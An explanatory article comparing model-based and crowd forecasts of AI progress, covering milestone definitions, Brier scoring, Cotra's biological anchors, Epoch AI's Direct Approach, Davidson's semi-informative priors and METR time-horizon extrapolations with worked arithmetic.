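# When explicit quantitative models and crowd judgment disagree about AI progress

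## What are model-based and crowd forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, or how likely they are to reach it by a given year. The two main kinds are model-based forecasts, which compute a date from written-down assumptions, and crowd forecasts, which pool many people's opinions. In 2026 the two kinds gave very different dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. It came from the AI Futures Project, a small group that builds models of AI development. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys regularly, put artificial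 general intelligence (AGI) at 2050.

The two dates are for different events. A superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research, and roughly marks the point at which a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecasts were also made at different times. The panel answered in April and May, and Lifland and colleagues wrote in November, after METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

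The forecasts still differ, but by less, when they cover more similar milestones. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. LEAP's median expert gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming it comes this century.

### Two ways of making a forecast

A model-based forecast uses a formula or simulation with explicit assumptions, such as how fast computing power grows and how much of it a given ability requires. A crowd forecast pools many people's judgments into a single figure or distribution. The people may be AI researchers, volunteers on a forecasting website, or superforecasters, who are people selected for their unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, made much the same distinction between "model-based" and "judgment-based"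 forecasts in a review of forecasts from around 2022, but its judgment-based category also included forecasts by influential individuals.

In practice, model-based forecasts contain a good deal of judgment, and crowd forecasts draw a good deal on models. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, simulates how AI might automate AI research. Only some of its parameters are based on data, and the AI Futures Project calls the rest "intuitive guesses". One of these guesses is the METR time horizon that would amount to full automation of coding. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a new AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.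 He also thought that the horizon was doubling every four months. If that rate stayed constant, AI would reach the lower requirement about 1.6 doublings, or some six months, sooner. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to full automation.

Modellers use judgment again after the calculation. In December 2025 Eli Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation. He moved that to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The adjusted figure is an all-things-considered forecast, meaning the modeller's own view after correcting for what the model leaves out. The November 2026 forecast is also one. Simple extrapolations had given dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the full model gave February 2027 once its makers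 kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. The six authors drew their conclusion, "likely in 2027", from all of these results.

Crowd forecasts also need some modelling. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Their headline date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. It may not be a year that any respondent gave. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the analyst makes judgment calls in both the fitting and the averaging. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress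 in 2026* instead uses the median of the forecasters' own medians as its crowd figure.

The distinction still matters to readers who disagree with a forecast. A reader who thinks Kokotajlo's one-year requirement is too low can change it and see how the forecast date changes. Readers can also pool the survey's answers differently if they doubt its 2047 forecast, but the answers don't include the beliefs behind them. LEAP partly addresses this by collecting written rationales.

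### What a date stands for

Most forecasters spread their probability of AGI arriving over many years, forming a probability distribution. The median is the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived, and the 10th percentile is the year by which they think there is a 10% chance.

Someone who forecasts "50% by 2040" thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never. They may give the year 2040 itself only a few per cent, and an arrival in 2033 would not refute them. Percentiles show how lopsided such forecasts can be. Lifland's adjusted forecast from December 2025 for full coding automation had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. The gap after the median is more than fifty years, compared with five before it, because progress can stall for decades but the event cannot arrive before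 the forecast is made.

In a distribution with a long tail like this, the most likely year (the mode) usually comes before the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

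LEAP's 2050 needs a different correction because it is a conditional forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does, and the median answers were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall probabilities of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which would reach 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the two medians may not come from the same person, but 2050 is clearly too early to represent the panel's view.

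A pooled distribution also combines each forecaster's uncertainty with the disagreement between forecasters, so a crowd of uncertain forecasters can have the same median and spread as one split into two confident camps.

A forecast given in words can hide as much as one given only as a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the AI Futures Project's November forecast. His *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". The two sides disagree about whether the event is likely, but their probabilities may differ by only a few percentage points.

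### How to score a probability

The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, since a forecast of 60% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

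Suppose that one forecaster gave an event 10%, another gave it 60%, and it happened. Their scores are

(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16.

If it had not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

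One outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of ten events, another gives 60%, and one event happens. The first has an average Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.34, where lower is better, even though the second did far better on the event that happened. Comparing forecasters therefore requires many resolved questions, and AGI is a single question that has not resolved. Forecasters can be scored on nearer questions, such as benchmark results a few months ahead, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), warns that skill at those may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away.

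### Inside view and outside view

Someone planning a kitchen renovation can estimate how long it will take by adding up the days each job needs or by asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The first method is the inside view, which reasons from how the particular case works, and the second is the outside view, which reasons from similar past cases.

AI forecasters use both inside and outside views, and Epoch AI sorted the models in its review accordingly. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model takes an inside view. It starts from the computation that nature needed to produce human intelligence and estimates when a developer could afford that much. Epoch AI put its median at 2052. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model takes an outside view. It treats the history of AI research as a run of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next attempt is to succeed. The simplest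 formula for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures, so after sixty failed years the chance of success in the next year is about 1.6%. Davidson generalised the rule because its plain form would have given AI an even chance of success on the first attempt. His median is later than 2100.

Both of these are models, so a model can take either an inside or an outside view. Crowd forecasts can also favor one view. Epoch AI judged that most of the judgment-based forecasts in its review took an inside view of recent progress. It reported that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, had moved its forecast dates earlier largely because its members switched from outside-view to inside-view models.

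An inside view leaves out whatever its maker did not think of. Lifland habitually corrects for this by moving his model's dates later, which seemed to work well at first. In April 2025 his model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he said 2030, which by the end of that year looked to him like the better figure. But omitted factors can also make an event happen sooner, and the next surprise was in that direction. In August 2026 even the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions gave less than 4% probability to the speed-up from AI that the group inferred from METR's report in November.

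The outside view's own weak point is the choice of cases to compare. Davidson had to decide what year AI research began, what counts as one attempt, and how likely success was at the start. The record of past failures does not determine any of these.

### The milestones

A date means little until one knows what is supposed to happen on it. These are the milestones that recur most often.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Who uses it |
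|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
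| AGI, as LEAP defines it | A commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human cost | Forecasting Research Institute |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people | Grace and colleagues |
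| Transformative AI | AI changes the world economy on the scale of the industrial revolution; some surveys take a year of world growth above 15% as the test | Economic and compute-based models |

The definition of HLMI varies between sources. In the AI Impacts surveys, which include the work by Grace and colleagues, it covers every task, including physical ones. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting survey, it means being better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median forecast was 2030. An older definition, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, requires only that machines do most professions as well as a typical human.

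Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast date by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labour. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. However, the forecasts reached 50% probability in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they note that respondents to the labour question had first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume undisrupted scientific activity. Specialists can also misdescribe these questions. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the question told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

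Forecasters don't reliably give harder milestones later dates. HLMI is more demanding than LEAP's AGI in most respects. It requires physical as well as mental work, every task instead of 90% of them, and a lower cost than human labour instead of up to five times as much. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 put HLMI at 2047, while LEAP's experts, who had seen more than two further years of rapid progress, put the easier milestone at 2050. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that most panelists agree it qualifies, but these requirements seem too slight to explain the reversal. More probably, the two groups hold different views, or people respond to the general idea of human-level AI more than to the details of a definition.

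Sarma and colleagues distinguish three things a forecaster may be predicting: the first existence of a capability, usually inside the company that built it; its use in ordinary products and workplaces; and a measurable effect on the economy or society. Computer scientists tend to forecast existence and economists tend to forecast effects, so a computer scientist may predict "AGI by 2030" and an economist "no major labour impact until 2045" without contradicting each other. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus also need criteria that a judge can check. These are usually narrower and easier to meet than the broad idea of AGI, which by itself tends to make a platform's dates earlier than a survey's.

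## How do compute-based models arrive at a date?

Compute-based models treat computing power as the main limit on AI progress. The modeller estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI with the required ability, projects how much a developer could afford each year, and finds the year in which the affordable amount passes the required amount. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a simple version of this forecast in 1988. He compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain, in operations per second, and forecast human-level AI in 2010, a date he later changed to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same comparison around 2000 and both got dates in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its own model and earlier ones.

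The best-known compute-based models date from 2020 to 2023. Their builders now forecast in other ways, but later models still use much of the same arithmetic.

### Effective compute

Modellers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them to train. Money, hardware and algorithms all affect how far a training run gets, so modellers multiply them together into one quantity, effective compute:

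E(t) = I(t) × F(t) × A(t)

I(t) is the money a developer spends on the largest training run in year t, F(t) is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and A(t) is the gain from better algorithms since some base year. If A(t) is 10, a developer can get the same result with a tenth of the computation. The AI becomes affordable once the product of these three terms, E(t), exceeds T, the computation needed to train it with base-year algorithms.

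Nobody knows T, so modellers give it a probability distribution. The probability of arrival by year t is the probability that T is smaller than E(t). Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calculates this by simulation. Each run draws random values for the requirement and the growth rates, and the forecast for a year is the share of runs in which I × F × A exceeds T.

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add up when expressed in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Suppose effective compute is 4 orders of magnitude short of the requirement, and that it grows each year by 0.20 from spending, 0.43 from algorithms and 0.13 from hardware. The gap closes in

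4 / (0.20 + 0.43 + 0.13) = 4 / 0.76 ≈ 5.3 years.

At half that growth rate, 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, closing the gap takes 10.5 years. In this example, an error in the growth rate moves the date more than an error in the requirement. If the true gap is 5 orders of magnitude instead of 4, the date is only 1.3 years later at the faster growth rate and 2.6 years later at the slower one. The spending and algorithm figures are near the middle of the ranges that Epoch AI used until October 2023.

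### Biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) applied this method to a "transformative model", a single system that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, but it did not represent the foundation's official view.

Nobody had trained such a system, so T could not be measured directly. Cotra used the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has several possible answers, depending on whether the training was one person's childhood or the whole of evolution. She turned each answer into a distribution, which she called an anchor, and weighted the anchors by plausibility. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological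 anchors”*, a summary that Cotra gave detailed feedback on.

| Anchor | What it assumes about the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
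| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with examples lasting up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with examples lasting up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | More than any of the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

Cotra used judgment in every row. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode worm. She set the lifetime anchor above the raw brain calculation, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because the raw figure implied a good chance that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would already have been transformative.

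The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight and take the most explaining. Cotra assumed that the AI would do about as much computation per second of experience as a brain does. That suggests how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the network has, and results from machine learning suggest how many training examples a network of that size needs. The total is

FLOP per second of experience × number of examples × seconds of experience per example.

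The last term is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be far longer for a skill whose results only show after months. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds and named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

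She put much less work into growth. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, levelling off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. Spending therefore contributes about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, hardware 0.12 and algorithms 0.10 to 0.15, for a total of roughly 0.4. This is close to the slower case in the example above.

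A rough calculation gives nearly the same date as the full model. If the anchors' weights are added up, starting with the anchor that needs the least compute, the total reaches half in the medium-horizon range, at around 10³⁵ FLOP. That was 12 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, closing the gap from 2020 would take 30 years, which leads to 2050. The full model gave transformative AI an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and its long-term ones too low, because researchers would eventually find other routes.

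In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, as Rose Hadshar recounts in a comparison of the model's inputs with those from a forecasting tournament. Part of the change came from correcting an underestimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. The estimate had been too low by a factor of nearly ten, equivalent to about two and a half years of growth at her rates. A bigger reason was that she now required a less capable AI. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since it would speed up everything after it. AI research also seemed learnable from shorter examples, which lowers T.

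The 2040 date was her personal forecast, informed by the model but not simply its output, and Epoch AI classed it as judgment-based.

### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, complained that Cotra's distribution for T covered more than 20 orders of magnitude and so told people little. In 2023 he and Tamay Besiroglu proposed estimating T from the measured performance of language models, without reference to biology. Barnett explained the idea in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*.

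The method starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size and training data. Researchers at Google DeepMind had trained more than 400 language models and fitted this one in 2022:

L = L₀ + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and a and b are constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero. L₀ remains because nobody can predict human writing perfectly.

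Predicting a date requires choosing a loss that counts as human-level. This can't be L₀, because reaching it would take infinite computation. Barnett chose one by asking how long a passage a judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. The passage gets longer as L approaches L₀, and for a statistically perfect judge its length is roughly inversely proportional to L − L₀. If the passage has to be longer than a whole scientific paper, the model can write papers that pass for real ones. Barnett argued that such a model must be as competent as the scientists who write real papers, since a judge could use any flaw in its reasoning to identify it.

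Epoch AI's central guess was that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as a perfect judge to tell a model's writing from a person's. Suppose the figure is 50. To fool a human judge for the length of a 10,000-token paper, a model then only has to fool a perfect judge for 200 tokens, and the scaling law gives the computation needed to reach that level.

The result is more like an upper limit on T than a best estimate, because an AI could transform science without being able to imitate scientists. Epoch AI therefore shifted the distribution downwards. It also lowered the probability of requirements that training runs had already met, since runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. The rest of the calculation is much like Cotra's, except that it uses distributions for the growth rates instead of single values.

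The default settings of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gave a median date of 2036 in May 2023, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The median was 2033 a year later, according to Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, and Epoch AI's page now shows 2029. Epoch AI told readers not to take the model's output as its authors' all-things-considered view. It offered the model as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation would predict if past trends in spending, hardware and algorithms continued.

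There were good reasons for that caution. The scaling law came from internet text, not scientific papers. The figure for human judges and the required passage length both came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, who had no reliable data on the first. Convergence Analysis varied these two guesses and found the forecast fairly sensitive to both. Barnett himself thought the most likely outcome was that the method would prove useless for forecasting, although he suspected that the existing models were even worse. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gave a considered view that differed from the model's output. It argued for a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043, while the model's original settings passed 50% in 2036.

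### Semi-informative priors

Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, designed his semi-informative priors to ignore almost everything known about AI except the record of failed attempts. In its simplest form, his generalisation of Laplace's rule gives the next attempt, after n failures, a chance of

1 / (n + 1/p),

where p is the chance that the very first attempt would have succeeded. Laplace's own rule sets p at one half.

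Suppose each year counts as one attempt, attempts began in 1956, and p was 1 in 300. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/364, or about 0.3%. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is m/(m + 363), which is 18% for 80 years and reaches 50% at 363 years. Davidson's own forecast mixed several versions of the rule, and Epoch AI lists it as 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

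The dates are late because a low first-year chance and a long run of failures both keep the yearly chance of success small, and only a success can raise it. A system that writes working software still counts as a failure if it falls short of the target. In the example, each further year without success moves the median date two years later, however much AI improved in that year. Davidson reduced this problem by also trying versions that defined an attempt as a given amount of research or computation, so faster-growing investment meant more attempts per year. The method is still better as a starting point for someone with no other evidence than as a forecast for someone who has seen recent AI systems.

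### Is enough computation enough?

A developer who can afford T may still not know how to build the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, argued that the brain's use of computation reveals little about machines that work differently. He expected a change of method that no one could describe as a more efficient use of the same computation. In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to aircraft, which nobody could build in 1900 and many people could build in 1920.

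Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the model was meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. Training one enormous network is a brute-force method. If someone finds a better one, AI will arrive before the model's date, so Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to expect an earlier date.

Karnofsky's reply depends on brute force eventually working. If large networks lack some necessary ability no matter how much they are trained, AI could arrive later than the model's dates. Cotra allowed for this only in part. She reserved 10% of the weight for requirements above all her anchors, and thought it about 80% likely that 2020 methods would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. In support of that estimate, Epoch AI pointed out that many algorithms behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive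 only once researchers had enough computation to run them.

The Direct Approach ties computation to measured performance, but it still depends on two assumptions that Sempere (2023) identified in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. One is that an AI whose work is indistinguishable from an expert's has the expert's ability, and the other is that performance will keep improving as current scaling laws predict. A reader of Barnett's essay suggested that if developers have already used all the scientific papers they can find, more training on other text might keep lowering the average loss without making a model better at science.

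The evidence since 2020 mostly favours the modellers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scaling laws have largely held and no change of the kind Yudkowsky expected has occurred. The closest came around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer while answering. Cotra's model doesn't account for that change because it counts only training compute.

Cotra's serious mistake was to underestimate the growth of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that it grew about 10.7-fold a year, whereas her assumptions imply about 2.5-fold. Algorithms account for most of the difference. They became about three times as efficient each year, while she had expected a gain of around 30%. Her main source was a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to two or three years because she expected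 progress on general abilities to be harder, and she acknowledged that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Progress at the frontier turned out to be faster than in the AlexNet study.

Growth of 10.7-fold a year is just over one order of magnitude, so the 12 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's anchors would take less than 12 years instead of 30. That gives a date around 2032 with the same anchors.

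Whether this vindicates the anchors is disputed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating T was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The corrected date agrees with many current forecasts, but that can't settle the question because those forecasts could also be wrong. Nobody will know the true requirement until someone has trained a transformative AI. The record so far supports the narrower claim that increasing effective compute has reliably made AI more capable.

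### What the modellers use now

Davidson then built his own compute-based model. Epoch AI wrote the code and presents the model in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. It keeps a requirement like Cotra's but adds a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own improvement by automating part of AI research. With Davidson's settings in 2023, the median was in the early 2040s. *Takeoff speeds update* later reran the model with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and with estimates of the research tasks that AI could already automate. This rerun put full automation of the economy at around 2030. Epoch AI has since built GATE, which places a similar calculation inside a model of the whole economy.

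The AI Futures Project also kept effective compute but dropped the comparison with the brain. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that benchmark results had become better evidence about the requirement by 2025, so it sets T by extrapolating METR's time horizons.

Cotra now works at METR. In January 2026 she posted predictions for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, based on trends in time horizons, combined benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue rather than biological anchors. She expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by December. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%, and wrote that for the first time she could see no solid trend that ruled it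 out.

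## How do trend extrapolations arrive at a date?

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster picks a measure of what AI systems can do, fits a line or curve to past results, and extends it until it reaches the level that counts as the milestone. The forecaster doesn't have to estimate how much computation an ability requires, and the arithmetic is simpler than in compute-based models. But the date still depends on which measure, curve and milestone level the forecaster chooses.

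### Benchmark scores and S-curves

The most common measures are benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks on which developers report the percentage an AI gets right. A straight line through these scores eventually goes above 100%, which is impossible. If the best score was 20% last year and is 50% now, a straight line gives 80% next year and 110% the year after.

Forecasters therefore fit an S-curve, usually the logistic function

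σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here x is the AI's ability relative to the test's difficulty and can take any value. The curve is steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. To extrapolate, the forecaster converts each score p into its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the x that produces that score. In the example, the log-odds rose from −1.39 to 0 in a year. At that rate, they would reach 1.39 after one more year and 2.77 after two, which correspond to scores of 80% and 94%.

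The flat ends of the curve also limit what a single benchmark can reveal. Once an AI answers nearly everything correctly, a large gain in ability barely changes its score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI assumes that each AI system has one overall capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

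expected score = σ(a × (C − D)).

A fitting program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. No system has to take every benchmark, because overlapping results connect old systems to new ones, much as chess ratings can compare two players who have never played each other. The index has no upper limit as long as people keep adding harder benchmarks.

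The ECI has an arbitrary zero and unit, like an IQ score. Only the formula guarantees that a ten-point gain means the same thing at 130 as at 160. The index also doesn't show how many points an AI needs to automate a job, so a forecaster who wants a date from it first has to connect it to something else.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses its time horizon in a unit that people can interpret, the time a human takes to complete a task. It uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to do them and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It relied on estimates for the rest.

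An AI system attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, with the formula set out in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)).

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

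A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and the AI doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people new to the project. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily replace a programmer for a day. This is one reason forecasters put the horizon needed for full automation of coding at months or years of work.

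The measurement is least certain for the best systems, because the suite has few long tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 7 hours. The estimate fell to 9 hours when METR instead counted the system's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The better results lowered the estimate because the fitted curve no longer had to slope gently to allow for those failures. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

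In November, it published results from a suite with longer tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems had reached a horizon of about a working week, and that this horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

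### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, its value after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d),

where H₀ is the horizon now and d is the doubling time. The time needed to reach a required horizon R follows by rearranging:

t = d × log₂(R / H₀).

The table applies this to a system with an 80% horizon of one hour, close to that of Opus 4.6. It counts a year of work as 2,000 hours. Each entry is the number of years until the horizon reaches that requirement.

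| Doubling time | 1.5 months of work | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 5.5 months | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 7 months | 4.6 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 8.3 |

The shortest and longest requirements are the ones Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland chose for the model behind *AI 2027*. They differ by a factor of 80, which is just over six doublings, so at a four-month doubling time the choice between them moves the date by only about two years. The doubling time matters more because the whole wait is proportional to it.

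Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days, about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for systems since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. Even if the trend continues unchanged, that interval alone puts the one-year requirement anywhere from 3.1 to 4.7 years away.

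There is also disagreement about whether the faster pace can last. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once a sizeable share of spending on computation went to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The 3.6-month figure from November does not yet show a slowdown.

Errors in the human task times have much less effect on the date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are 2.3 times too long, the true starting point is 1.2 doublings lower, which delays the date by about five months at a four-month doubling time. However, METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks,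 which would distort long and short task times differently and could change the doubling time too.

A more serious problem is that human time may be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in length adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for the AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the years when the leading systems' time horizons rose from 2 to 30 minutes may overstate how fast they will gain on longer tasks. The objection is weaker for trends fitted only to recent systems, whose horizons are already well beyond 30 minutes.

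In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his required 80% horizon from three years to one. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that he also cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and that his median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the formula, starting from a one-hour horizon, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 19 months and the lower requirement by another 6. About three quarters of that change therefore comes from the doubling time, which is the input with better evidence, since METR's new trend was faster and newly tested systems had kept to it.

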